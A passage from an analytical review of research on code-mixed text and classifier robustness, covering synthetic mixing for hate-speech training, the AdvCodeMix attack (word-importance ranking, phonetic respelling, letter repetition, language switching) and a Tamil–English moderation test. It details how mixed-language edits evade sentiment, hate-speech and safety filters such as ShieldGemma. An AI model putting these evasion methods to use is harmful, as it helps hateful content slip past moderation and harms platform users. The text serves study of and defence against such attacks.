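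This fits Tan and Joty's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because t-SNE distorts distances and they judged the plots by eye. The plots also include only single-language sentences, so they don't show where the model places mixed ones. Making the representations of different languages more alike isn't enough to make a good classifier, because an encoder can discard information about meaning along with information about language. Domain-adversarial training directly aims to make those representations alike, and it produced the least accurate of the four models on ordinary text.

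### Mixed training data for hate speech

Before CAT, researchers had tried synthetic mixed text on hate speech to make up for scarce labels. Samanta, Ganguly and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Improved Sentiment Detection via Label Transfer from Monolingual to Synthetic Code-Switched Text*, started from labelled English tweets. Their program translated each tweet into Hindi, replaced a phrase or clause of the English with the corresponding Hindi in Latin letters, and kept the label. It produced up to four versions of each tweet, translated each version back into English, and kept the one closest to the original.

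The test data were real Hindi–English tweets, 1,500 hateful or abusive and 2,500 normal. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged). It was 0.48 after training on real mixed tweets, 0.52 after training on synthetic text alone and 0.54 after training on both.

The first of these scores is easy to beat. The published figures appear to be averages over the two classes, weighted by size, because a precision and recall of 0.63 for a single class could not produce an F1 of 0.52. If so, a program that called every tweet harmless would get a precision of 0.39, a recall of 0.625 and an F1 of 0.48. The classifier trained on real tweets got 0.40, 0.62 and 0.48, so it had probably learnt to flag almost nothing. Samanta and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better balance between the classes, since they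 could generate as many hateful examples as they needed. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that mixing itself helped.

A second approach uses real mixed text without labels. Nayak and Joshi (2022), in *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT*, collected 52.93 million romanised sentences from Twitter, each with at least two Hindi and two English words. They continued pretraining three encoders, including mBERT and XLM-R, on these sentences by training them to predict hidden tokens. The extra pretraining raised XLM-R's F1 score from 61.57 to 66.43 after fine-tuning on mixed-language sentiment labels. Unlike CAT, this method exposes a model to the spellings and switching habits of real users. Jagdale, Khade and colleagues (2024), in *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification*, found that the HingBERT family also beat ordinary BERT models on two Hindi–English hate speech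 datasets.

Extra pretraining can weaken a model's other skills. In the retrieval test described earlier, Mazumder and colleagues found that the XLM-R version of HingBERT became better at matching mixed text to English, but its success at finding the Hindi translation of an English sentence fell from 59% to 15%. A t-SNE plot showed English and mixed sentences merging while Hindi stayed apart. A version pretrained on both Latin and Devanagari text found the Hindi translation 83% of the time, even though its plot showed mixed sentences lying between the English and Hindi ones and only partly overlapping them, so merged clusters are not a reliable sign of good alignment.

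The same researchers then trained encoders to represent the English, Hindi and mixed versions of a sentence more similarly. This raised XLM-R's score for consistent hate detection across the three kinds of text from 0.63 to 0.67.

Detection can also improve without additional mixed text. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) added monolingual Hindi and English hate-speech examples to about 3,200 labelled Hindi–English tweets, and the best F1 score for hateful tweets rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Training on Hindi examples alone gave 0.60 and on English examples alone 0.54, even though the Hindi was in Devanagari and most of the test tweets were in Latin letters. The added examples did little to improve detection of sarcastic or subjective hate.

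The model that reached an F1 of 0.63 had scored 0.52 before the additions, but the F1 scores alone don't show that it missed less hate and flagged more harmless tweets. Its recall rose from 0.43 to 0.66, so its miss rate fell from 57% to 34%, while its precision fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With 249 hateful and 437 harmless tweets in the test, those figures imply that the false-flag rate roughly doubled, from about 13% to about 25%. A platform might have achieved part of the reduction in misses just by lowering its threshold for flagging tweets.

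Labelling single words instead of whole posts is a more recent idea. In *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, Niederreiter and Gromann (2025) trained XLM-R to mark each offensive word. They tested it on German rap lyrics, which borrow heavily from English, and on a dataset drawn from several sources.

| Training data | Sentences | F1, rap lyrics | F1, several sources |
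|---|---|---|---|
| German | 585 | 72.37 | 65.45 |
| German and English, unmixed | 1,810 | 82.67 | 81.43 |
| German–English, mixed | 250 | 59.15 | 62.27 |

The model trained on separate German and English examples performed much better, and it also recognised 11 of 13 newly coined insults, many of which joined an English word to a German one. This suggests that a developer with plenty of labelled examples in both languages may not need mixed ones. It doesn't establish that unmixed examples are better, because there were seven times as many of them and they came from different websites. Niederreiter and Gromann looked only at explicit insults, which suit a word-by-word method.

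The broader literature is no more decisive. In their survey *A Two-Way Street*, Mazumder and Anil (2026) rate continued pretraining as the stronger method where a large mixed corpus exists, but most language pairs lack one. They consider single-language examples most useful as a supplement, and say it is unclear whether synthetic mixing works better than other ways of expanding the training data.

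The quality of synthetic text probably matters a great deal. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends a small, filtered set over a large, noisy one. It describes substitution by word alignment, the kind of method CAT uses, as an option that needs few resources but requires grammatical checks. Developers can now generate mixed sentences with a large language model instead. *Small Wins Big* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro this way to create training data for detecting sarcasm, and two bilingual annotators checked a sample of the output.

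### Natural mixing and searched-for mixing

None of these hate-speech experiments included an attack. They measured gains on posts that people wrote for each other or, in the German case, on lyrics and rewritten posts. The CAT results suggest that a classifier which handles such text better may not be harder to fool. The models trained with translated data and with CAT had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary text, 77.25% and 77.10%, but the CAT model did 7.6 points better under the Hindi and Urdu attack.

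Repeated attempts also limit how much better training data can protect a model. In the earlier rough calculation, an attack with 240 attempts, each with a 1% chance of fooling the model, succeeded 91% of the time. If better training data halves that chance to 0.5%, errors on randomly mixed text also halve, which would be an excellent benchmark result, but the attack still succeeds 70% of the time. With 96 attempts, the same improvement lowers the attack's success rate from 62% to 38%, so a defence helps more when the attacker has fewer languages to choose from or fewer attempts.

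Mixtures found by adversarial search also differ in kind from natural ones. Tan and Joty asked bilinguals to mix some of the sentences that Bumblebee had attacked. For "Everything I say is true", one wrote "Everything I say, *sach hai*", switching to Hindi for the whole of "is true". Bumblebee produced "*jo* I say is true", with a Hindi relative pronoun in place of "everything". Pretraining on tweets should help with the bilingual's sentence, but few tweets will resemble Bumblebee's.

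Hate-speech classifiers may have a further weakness, because they can score well on the benchmarks by relying on individual words. In experiments by Mazumder, Kumar and Patro, a simple word-counting classifier trained on the mixed tweets reached an F1 of 0.51, close to the best encoder's 0.54. After the researchers added Hindi and English examples, the encoders gave more weight to explicit words such as "murder". That is sensible for ordinary posts, but it may also make it obvious to an attacker which word to replace. Whether the replacement works depends on how well the model recognises the word in the other language, including its romanised spellings.

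A direct test would compare two hate-speech classifiers, one based on plain XLM-R and one on its HingBERT version, by attacking each separately with romanised Hindi replacements. Bilinguals would check that the replacements preserved the meaning, and the researchers would count misses and false flags for the original posts, random mixtures and the mixtures the search found.

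## An attack on Hindi–English and Bengali–English sentiment classifiers

Tan and Joty's programs mixed other languages into English sentences. On an Indian platform, much of the text is mixed before anyone tries to fool a model, and the classifier may have learnt from such text. In *AdvCodeMix*, Das, Basak and colleagues (2022) trained five models to label mixed tweets as positive, negative or neutral, then altered words in the tweets until the label changed. Only one of their three alterations switched a word's language, while the other two changed its spelling.

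### Choosing the words to attack

The program starts by finding the words that matter most to the model. It replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and compares the model's output before and after. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to label *y* for tweet *x*, and *x*∖*w* for the tweet with word *w* hidden. If the label stays the same, the importance of the word is

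*S*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*∖*w*).

If hiding the word changes the label to *y′*, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability, *p*(*y′* | *x*∖*w*) − *p*(*y′* | *x*).

A model might give the tweet "Script ta khub tiring chilo amar mote, aro onek better hote parto" (Bengali–English for "The script was very tiring in my opinion, it could have been much better") a probability of 0.80 for negative and 0.15 for neutral. Hiding the particle *ta* might lower the negative probability to 0.79, for a score of 0.01. If hiding "tiring" changes the label to neutral, with 0.30 for negative and 0.60 for neutral, the score is the 0.50 fall in negative plus the 0.45 rise in neutral, or 0.95, and the program attacks "tiring" first.

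The score comes with small changes from TextFooler, an attack that swaps English words for synonyms, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

### Three ways to change a word

The program takes the two, four or eight most important words and tries three changes on each, in this order:

1. Phonetic respelling replaces a group of letters with one that sounds similar. Bengali *bhalo* ("good") becomes *valo*, and Hindi *gajab* ("surprising") becomes *gazb*.
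2. Letter repetition turns Hindi *mafi* ("pardon") into *mafii*.
3. Language switching replaces a word with its equivalent in the other language, so *bacha* becomes "baby" and *byaah* becomes "wedding".

The program stops as soon as the label changes. If all three changes fail, it keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. Das and colleagues put the spelling changes first because these alter only part of a word, so the program never tries the English word if *valo* has already changed the label.

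Like Bumblebee, the attack needs the model's probabilities, but it takes few queries. A 12-word tweet takes at most 37, with one for the original, 12 for ranking the words and up to 24 for the changes. TextFooler averaged 166 queries against BERT on film reviews of about 20 words.

### How mixed the tweets were

The Hindi–English tweets come from a 2017 contest that Patra, Das and Das (2018) describe in *Sentiment Analysis of Code-Mixed Indian Languages*. The organisers searched Twitter for common romanised words, mostly sentiment words, and labelled the results by hand. *Preparing Bengali-English Code-Mixed Corpus for Sentiment Analysis of Indian Languages* (Mandal, Mahata and Das, 2018) describes a similar method for building the Bengali–English set. Das and colleagues tested their models on 1,846 Hindi–English tweets, averaging 12 words, and 943 Bengali–English tweets, averaging 15.

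They describe the amount of mixing with the Code-Mixing Index (CMI), which Das and Gambäck (2014) proposed in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*. For a text of *n* tokens, of which *u* belong to no particular language (names and emoticons, for example) and *m* belong to the most frequent language,

CMI = 100 × (1 − *m* / (*n* − *u*)).

A text in one language scores 0, and an equal mixture of two languages scores 50, the maximum for two languages. The tweet about the script has nine Bengali words and three English ones, so it scores 25. The average score was 18.57 for the Hindi–English data and 22.1 for the Bengali–English data, or roughly two or three words per tweet from the less frequent language.

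*Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) points out that measures like the CMI ignore word order, so a tweet that switches once can score the same as one that switches at every other word. The index also depends on how annotators treat borrowed words. In "bhai jan duaa hei k appki film sooper dooper hit ho" ("Brother, I pray that your film will be a super duper hit"), Patra and colleagues tagged only "sooper" as English, which gives a CMI of 9. If "film", "dooper" and "hit" also count as English, the CMI is 36.

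Switching a word can make a tweet less mixed. If the program replaces "tiring" with a Bengali word, that tweet's CMI falls from 25 to about 17.

### Results for the five models

Two of the models, Bi-LSTM-CNN and Bi-GRU-CNN, combine a network that processes the words in both directions with one that detects short patterns. The others are a Transformer, mBERT, and a char-CNN, which processes letters instead of words. The table gives each model's F1 score before the attack and when the program could change up to two, four or eight words.

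| Languages | Model | Before | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi–English | Bi-LSTM-CNN | 0.880 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| Hindi–English | Bi-GRU-CNN | 0.905 | 0.542 | 0.372 | 0.302 |
| Hindi–English | Transformer | 0.874 | 0.558 | 0.450 | 0.381 |
| Hindi–English | char-CNN | 0.871 | 0.544 | 0.395 | 0.334 |
| Hindi–English | mBERT | 0.892 | 0.720 | 0.581 | 0.482 |
| Bengali–English | Bi-LSTM-CNN | 0.897 | 0.715 | 0.483 | 0.330 |
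| Bengali–English | Bi-GRU-CNN | 0.893 | 0.726 | 0.508 | 0.350 |
| Bengali–English | Transformer | 0.898 | 0.685 | 0.473 | 0.315 |
| Bengali–English | char-CNN | 0.860 | 0.619 | 0.496 | 0.419 |
| Bengali–English | mBERT | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.701 | 0.516 |

Das and colleagues report that the attack cut F1 by nearly 53% for Hindi–English and 51% for Bengali–English. These figures match the average drop in percentage points at eight words. Relative to the original scores, F1 fell by about 60% and 57%.

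mBERT was the most robust model throughout, which Das and colleagues put down to its multilingual pretraining and its use of word pieces. They also call char-CNN more robust than the remaining three, but on Hindi–English it did worse than the Transformer at every level, and on Bengali–English it had the lowest score of all after two words. Reading letters, as some moderation systems in production do, was therefore not much protection here.

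With two words changed, the average loss was 31 points for Hindi–English and 18 for Bengali–English. With eight words changed, the gap had almost closed. Tweet length may explain part of this. Das and colleagues found short sentences easier to attack because a single word contributes more to the prediction. They didn't run a control with randomly chosen changes, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from the search and how much from messy spelling in general.

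Das and colleagues' Hindi–English score of 0.892 before the attack is puzzlingly high. The best system in the 2017 contest reached an F1 of 0.569, and Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020), in *GLUECoS*, got 0.582 from mBERT on a subset of the same data. Das and colleagues' training and test sets are 75% and 10% of the size of the contest's 18,461 tweets, so they probably pooled the data and split it again, but Khanuja and colleagues also made their own split and scored far lower. One possible cause of the high score is near-identical tweets in the training and test sets. A model that had memorised tweets would score well on them and then lose much of that score when their words changed, which would exaggerate the effect of the attack. The Bengali–English scores are less surprising, because Mandal and colleagues had already reached 0.812 with a simpler system.

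### Language switching or respelling?

Das and colleagues give a "perturbation success rate" for each technique, in per cent:

| Technique | Bengali–English | Hindi–English |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic respelling | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| Letter repetition | 93.08 | 90.52 |
| Language switching | 79.94 | 87 |

Das and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of words in the vocabulary that a technique could successfully change. The 79.94% therefore means that the program could switch about four words in five. It doesn't show whether any of those switches affected a label, so the rates can't establish that switching fools the models slightly less often than repeated letters do. Das and colleagues still treat the rates as a measure of effectiveness, and they name respelling as the best technique for Hindi–English, although letter repetition has a higher rate in their own figures.

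The published results therefore don't show how much of the 51- and 53-point drops came from code-mixing. Rerunning the attack with switching turned off would have shown this.

The paper's sample tweets add a little evidence. One Bengali–English tweet appears in 15 altered versions, for five models at three levels. Only one version contains a switched word, where *tmio* ("you too") became "youtoo", and the label didn't change. A Hindi–English tweet also appears in 15 versions, eight of which contain a switched word. In one of these eight, two switches changed the Transformer's label without any respelling, but one of the switches mistranslated "dumb", meaning stupid, as *goonga*, the Hindi for "mute".

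Phonetic respelling alone can do this much damage, without any language switching. In *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal (2023) repeated the attack using only phonetic respelling, on a different set of Hindi–English posts, and kept changing words until the label changed. mBERT's F1 fell from 0.612 to 0.263, a loss of 57%, compared with 46% in the eight-word Hindi–English attack. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because the data differ and Mamta and colleagues did not use the eight-word limit. The result fits Tan and Joty's finding that Hindi in Latin letters did more harm to inference models than Hindi in Devanagari.

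Switching languages might still add to the attack's effect if a classifier relies mainly on words from one language. In Mandal and colleagues' positive training tweets, English positive words outnumber Bengali ones by 1,187 to 587.

### Would a reader notice?

Das and colleagues asked volunteers to rate the similarity of altered tweets to the originals from 0 (most similar) to 4 (least similar). For mBERT on Hindi–English, the average rating rose from 0.21 with two words to 0.92 with four and 1.04 with eight. Every other average was below 0.9. Das and colleagues conclude that the altered sentences are very similar to the originals.

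The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Each volunteer rated 100 items per model, but Das and colleagues don't report how many volunteers there were, how fluent they were in both languages or how much they agreed. The program's early stopping also improves the averages for the less robust models, because it leaves many tweets with fewer changes than the limit allows.

Some individual ratings are hard to reconcile. In one Bengali tweet, the eight-word attack on mBERT changed *vipode pore jabo* ("I'll get into trouble") to *vipodeeee p0re xbo*, and the volunteers rated the result 0.2, meaning almost identical to the original. Another tweet, which begins "Denmark er movie Festen conventional film theke ekdom alada" ("The Danish film Festen is completely different from conventional films"), became "Denmark errr muvie Festen conventttonal film theke ekdom alad", with more changes after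 that, and was rated 3.125. All eight changes in this tweet were respellings, and they did not change mBERT's label.

Eight words also make up two-thirds of an average Hindi–English tweet and just over half of an average Bengali–English one. A limit of two words, about 17% of a Hindi–English tweet, is closer to what people usually mean by a small change, and with that limit mBERT lost 17 points of F1. TextFooler changed a similar share of words in short English film reviews, 16.7%, and lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but it is one of the two synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues' judges said often failed to preserve meaning.

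Other researchers have run more careful checks. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge 100 sentences per task and also classify the altered sentences, which directly tests whether the correct label still applies. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024), a study of spelling changes in Indian languages, used three native speakers for each language. For the phonetic changes, however, the speakers listened to recordings, which can show that two spellings sound alike but not that a reader would recognise the new one.

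### Offensive tweets and a defence based on sound

Sentiment differs from toxicity, since an angry complaint about a film is negative but harmless, and a hateful post can be cheerful. Like Tan and Joty, Das and colleagues counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

Mamta and colleagues attacked classifiers that label Hindi–English tweets as non-offensive, abusive or hate-inducing, a task closer to moderation than sentiment classification is. Respelling 53% of the words lowered BERT's F1 from 0.760 to 0.338. They don't report missed offensive tweets separately from harmless tweets wrongly flagged.

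They also tested two defences, running a new attack against each defended model. Extra pretraining on 33,014 Hindi–English sentences raised the F1 under attack only from 0.338 to 0.368. The same model had scored 0.543 on adversarial sentences generated against the original BERT, so here too, testing on those older sentences greatly overstated how well a defence worked.

The second defence gave the model a phonetic code alongside each word. The Soundex algorithm produces this code by keeping the first letter, dropping the vowels and turning the other consonants into digits, so *acha*, *achha* and *acchha* (spellings of a Hindi word for "okay") all become A200. With these codes, BERT's F1 under a fresh attack was 0.571. Soundex also gives Hindi *yar* ("friend") and English "year" the same code, so the model still needs the words themselves to tell them apart.

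The models in these experiments are now outdated, but romanised text still causes difficulty. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a test on triage messages in six Indian languages in which F1 was 5 to 12 points lower for romanised text than for native script. Mazumder and colleagues found that a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, also aligned mixed text poorly with English and Hindi. Extra training on parallel sentences raised its score for balanced alignment from 22.08 to 79.59.

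A developer would need to know whether switching languages or respelling words causes the errors, because sound codes can help only with respelling. *Byaah* and "wedding" mean the same thing but have different codes, B000 and W352. Sound codes also fail to match some respellings, such as *bhalo* (B400) and *valo* (V400).

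## A Tamil–English test of hate-speech moderation

In June 2026, Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues measured misses and false flags separately for hate speech, which none of the studies that attacked inference and sentiment models had done. They put the same texts through one moderation system in English, in a Tamil–English mixture and in Tamil, without running an attack. When the text was mixed, the system let through fewer hateful posts, flagged more harmless ones and sent more than twice as many posts to human reviewers.

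### Where the texts came from

The English texts were written by language models, not social media users. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write about 34 identity groups. The prompts were negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers often added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. After discarding refusals, they labelled 7,838 texts, 3,641 as hateful and 4,197 as not hateful. Many of the non-hateful texts are unusual, since 53% of those from GPT-4 contain profanity. Becker, Jongen and Kolbe (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, found that newer models have safeguards against writing hateful text, so the collection reflects the style of older models.

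Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues mixed the languages using a method adapted from *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025). Yang and Chai gave GPT-4 Turbo the same sentence in two languages and told it to swap randomly chosen words or phrases at points where the two sentence structures match. They then discarded sentences that had too little switching, that had drifted in meaning according to an automatic similarity score, or that GPT-4 Turbo itself rated as unnatural, incoherent or hard to read.

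Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues removed about 1,000 of the pairs they had generated, a quarter of the total, because the meaning had changed, the text was garbled or the label no longer fitted. That left 3,017 test texts in each version. They inspected only 500 pairs by hand, so they must have removed at least half of the 1,000 some other way, which they don't describe. They acknowledge that the remaining texts may under-represent the noisiest and most ambiguous code-mixing.

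Some odd sentences remain. "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" became "Pacific Islanders *oru* racial group indigenous", where *oru* is Tamil for "a". "Indigenous" would not normally come at the end in either language. In one of the published hateful pairs, a sentence that ridicules people with mental health problems became something closer to "they are fun", which is arguably milder. The researchers romanised some examples for publication and don't report how many test texts had Tamil in its own script, although the choice of script made a large difference in Tan and Joty's Hindi test.

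### Three actions and two frozen cut-offs

The detector was mBERT, fine-tuned on English texts from the same collection. Its scores feed the three-way rule described earlier, which allows texts below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 and sends the rest to review. The researchers wanted as few reviews as possible while missing at most 5% of hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones, and they tried 40 values for each cut-off on 738 English examples. The chosen pair missed 4.8%, wrongly flagged 7.3% and sent 13.4% of all texts to review. The lower cut-off is so low because of the limit on misses. The next value up, 0.036, would have sent fewer texts to review but presumably missed more than 5% of the hateful ones. The upper cut-off is the lowest value they tried, and false flags were well below the 10% limit, so trying lower values might have found a pair that needed fewer reviews.

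They then kept both cut-offs fixed for all three versions of the test texts. A platform that set up its system on English posts and then received mixed ones would be in the same position.

### What changed when the text was mixed

| Version | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.138 |
| Tamil–English | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.297 |
| Tamil | 0.009 | 0.060 | 0.637 |

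The system treated the mixed version differently from the English one in about 27% of cases (95% confidence interval 25% to 28%). All three changes between English and mixed text were statistically significant.

The English figures may overstate the detector's performance. It was trained on English texts that the same six models wrote in response to the same few prompts, so the English test texts were unusually similar to its training data.

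About half of the test texts were hateful, a far higher share than on most platforms. The table below applies the rates to 1,000 posts, assuming that either 500 or 50 of them are hateful.

| Out of 1,000 posts | 500 hateful, English | 500 hateful, mixed | 50 hateful, English | 50 hateful, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 20 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 35 | 52 | 66 | 99 |
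| Posts sent to review | 138 | 297 | about 160 | about 390 |

The last two review figures are estimates. They rest on the published transition tables, which give the percentage of texts that moved from each action to each other action:

| Label | Action on English | Mixed: allow | Mixed: review | Mixed: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Allow | 64.6 | 33.9 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Review | 1.9 | 69.8 | 28.3 |
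| Harmless | Flag | 0.9 | 32.4 | 66.7 |
| Hateful | Allow | 8.6 | 79.3 | 12.1 |
| Hateful | Review | 4.5 | 58.0 | 37.6 |
| Hateful | Flag | 0.3 | 11.2 | 88.5 |

Together with the overall rates, these percentages imply that mixing raised the share of harmless texts sent to review from about 16% to about 40%, and the share of hateful texts sent to review from about 11% to about 19%. Most of the reviewers' extra work therefore came from harmless texts.

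By the same arithmetic, the system allowed about 58 hateful texts in English. When these texts were code-mixed, it sent 46 to review, flagged 7 and allowed 5. Of the roughly 1,390 hateful texts it had flagged or sent to review in English, it allowed only about 11 (less than 1%) once they were mixed.

But the fall in misses depends on counting review as a success. The share of hateful texts that the system flagged automatically fell from about 85% to about 80%. On a platform with no reviewers, which leaves up everything it doesn't flag, the same scores would have raised the miss rate from about 15% to about 20%. Where there are reviewers, they need to understand the Tamil, and the experiment didn't include any human decisions.

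### Why so much mixed text went to review

The system allows a text only if it scores below 0.031, which means the detector must give it about a 97% probability of being harmless. A detector trained on English will probably not give a score that low to a sentence that is only partly in familiar language. If mixing raised a harmless sentence's score from 0.01 to 0.10, the system would send it to review even though the detector still gave it a 90% probability of being harmless. This is an inference, because Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues don't publish the distribution of scores. It fits the Tamil results, where even less of the text was familiar and 64% went to review.

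Uncertainty can't fully explain the changes in scores, because it should pull scores towards the middle from both ends, and many middle scores rose. Of the harmless texts that the system had marked for review in English, it flagged 28% and allowed only 2% when they were code-mixed.

One possible cause is that the names of groups often stay in English in the mixed texts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Mazumder and colleagues' finding that encoders give English words more weight than Hindi ones in mixed text also supports this explanation. The system allowed the English sentence about Pacific Islanders but flagged the mixed version, which kept the group's name intact and jumbled the rest. Nobody has tested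 this explanation by also translating the group names in the mixed texts. The Tamil-only results are consistent with it, since their false-flag rate did not differ significantly from the English rate.

Part of the extra reviewing may come from keeping the cut-offs fixed. The miss rate on mixed text was 1.1%, far below the 5% limit, so an operator who retuned the system on mixed examples could probably raise the lower cut-off and allow many more harmless posts. The number depends on how well the detector still ranks hateful texts above harmless ones, which can't be determined from the published rates.

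### Tamil alone and two other detectors

Tamil-only text changed the system's action in 56% of cases, about twice as often as mixed text. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues attribute this to the system's general weakness in Tamil and treat the mixed result as a separate problem, because only mixing raised false flags. Both results could also come from the same weakness to different degrees, since the English words in mixed text may give the detector enough information to make wrong decisions with high confidence.

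Tamil is difficult even for much larger models. In Yang and Chai's tests of general knowledge, GPT-4o got 85.6% of questions right in English, 82.1% in Hindi–English and 70.8% in Tamil–English, its lowest score across 11 language pairs. A Hindi–English version of the moderation test might therefore show smaller changes.

The choice of detector mattered more than any of this. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried two existing models without fine-tuning them on the HateBench texts. They used English text to choose new cut-offs for each model.

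| Detector | Misses (%), English → mixed | False flags (%), English → mixed | Reviews (%), English → mixed | Changed actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned mBERT | 4.0 → 1.1 | 6.9 → 10.4 | 13.8 → 29.7 | 26.5 |
| MetaHateBERT | 4.5 → 1.4 | 2.9 → 43.6 | 46.3 → 44.3 | 60.8 |
| HateBERT | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 0 |

HateBERT sent everything to review. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), its developers continued BERT's pretraining on comments from banned Reddit communities, and the resulting model needs fine-tuning for a particular task. Without that step, its output layer probably could not identify hate speech, and the scores stayed in the middle. Its perfect stability is therefore no evidence that it can handle code-mixing.

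MetaHateBERT is named after MetaHate, a collection of English hate-speech datasets. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025) describes MetaHate as 1.2 million social media comments from 36 datasets, about 21% of them hateful. With MetaHateBERT, mixing hardly changed the number of reviews, but it raised false flags from 29 to 436 per 1,000 harmless texts. On a platform where 950 of every 1,000 posts are harmless, 414 of those 950 would be wrongly flagged instead of 28.

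So unfamiliar text doesn't always make a detector flag less. Chapagain et al. note that "black" is among the frequent words in MetaHate's hateful comments, alongside slurs and swearing, so MetaHateBERT may have learnt to react to group names. It may also treat Tamil in Latin letters as slang or disguised insults. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. Misses fell with MetaHateBERT too, but that is expected when a detector flags nearly half of all harmless posts.

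### Two rules for deferring to reviewers

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested two ways to reduce automatic mistakes by sending more posts to people. The first uses the detector's confidence. If *p* is the probability it gives to hate, its confidence is

*c* = max(*p*, 1 − *p*),

and the system sends the post to review when *c* is below 0.965. Because *c* depends only on *p*, this is really the original rule with cut-offs of 0.035 and 0.965. The lower one has hardly moved, and the upper one has risen a long way from 0.80. As one would expect, false flags fell and misses changed little.

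Under the second rule, the system decides separately on the English and mixed versions of a post, keeps the action if the decisions agree, and sends the post to review if they don't.

| Rule for mixed text | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-offs | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.297 |
| Confidence | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.355 |

For every 1,000 test texts, the confidence rule adds 120 reviews and the disagreement rule adds 58. The disagreement rule's results follow from the transition table. A hateful post now gets through only if the system allows both versions, as it did for about 5 of the 58 it had missed in English. A harmless post is flagged only if the system flags both versions, as it did for two-thirds of the harmless posts it had flagged in English.

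The disagreement rule has a practical problem, because a platform receives only the mixed post. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used the original English text as the second version, but a platform would have to translate the post, at some expense and with some errors. If the translation were as good as the original English, the platform could also act on the English alone. That would mean 138 reviews per 1,000 texts instead of 355, but more misses and more false flags than under the disagreement rule.

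Both rules also disadvantage users, because a post in review may appear late or not at all. The researchers warn that the delays would mostly affect communities that often mix languages.

### Tests that found more misses

Other experiments have found that detectors miss more hate speech when languages are mixed, though none closely replicates this one. For *HateCheckHIn*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) wrote short Hindi test sentences about ten groups and separate tests that mix Hindi with English. They tested Perspective API and two versions of mBERT that they had fine-tuned on different sets of tweets. The table gives miss rates in per cent.

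| Classifier | Hindi only | Mixed, Hindi in Devanagari | Mixed, romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, HASOC-2021 tweets | 31 | 51 | 95 |
| mBERT, CONSTRAINT-2021 tweets | 47 | 53 | 35 |
| Perspective API | 30 | 34 | 54 |

The two mBERT models started from the same encoder, but romanised mixing made one miss nearly all the hate and the other detect more of it. Whether mixing lowers or raises detection evidently depends a great deal on the examples used for fine-tuning. The tests have only about 150 sentences in each mixed category, built from 15 or 16 templates, and they include no harmless mixed sentences, so they can't measure false flags.

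Two differences probably explain why misses were more common here than in the Tamil test. The classifiers had no review option, so any hateful text below the single threshold counted as a miss. The mixing was also different. In the published examples, a harmless English opening such as "I totally agree with you" comes before a hateful clause in Hindi, whereas random replacement can leave a group's name and the insult in English.

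The language of the abusive word seems to matter a lot. Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, ran Detoxify, an English toxicity model, on two collections of Hindi–English text. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 98.5% of abusive posts that contained English profanity but only 6.7% of those with romanised Hindi slurs. It also flagged 63% of 199 harmless posts that contained slang or quoted abuse. The posts with English profanity and those with Hindi slurs were not versions of the same text, so other differences in content may explain some of the gap in detection, but probably not much.

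Chebolu and colleagues then trained classifiers to weight Detoxify and two other warning signals according to context. This raised the F1 score on explicit slurs from 0.680 to 0.739. On romanised Hindi the score was 0.768, no better than the 0.770 scored by a classifier without the signals.

The closest test using text mixed by real people involves prompts for image generators. For *Going PLACES* (2026), students in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote prompts, often in mixed language, that led to harmful images. The researchers translated the non-English parts with Google Translate and ran both versions through Perspective API and ShieldGemma, a safety model from Google. Of the prompts marked unsafe in English, about 25% passed Perspective when mixed, and 39% passed ShieldGemma.

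Those percentages leave out the prompts that changed from safe to unsafe. Perspective marked 5.27% of all prompts unsafe only in English and 4.97% unsafe only when mixed, so the total it marked unsafe barely changed. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 2.13% and 1.57%. One prompt that was marked safe after translation asked for a man holding *igiya*, which is Hausa for "rope". The comparison has no correct labels, so some of the prompts that passed may have been harmless. For Perspective at least, the effect of mixing looks more like instability than a reliable way past the filter.

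### What an attacker might achieve

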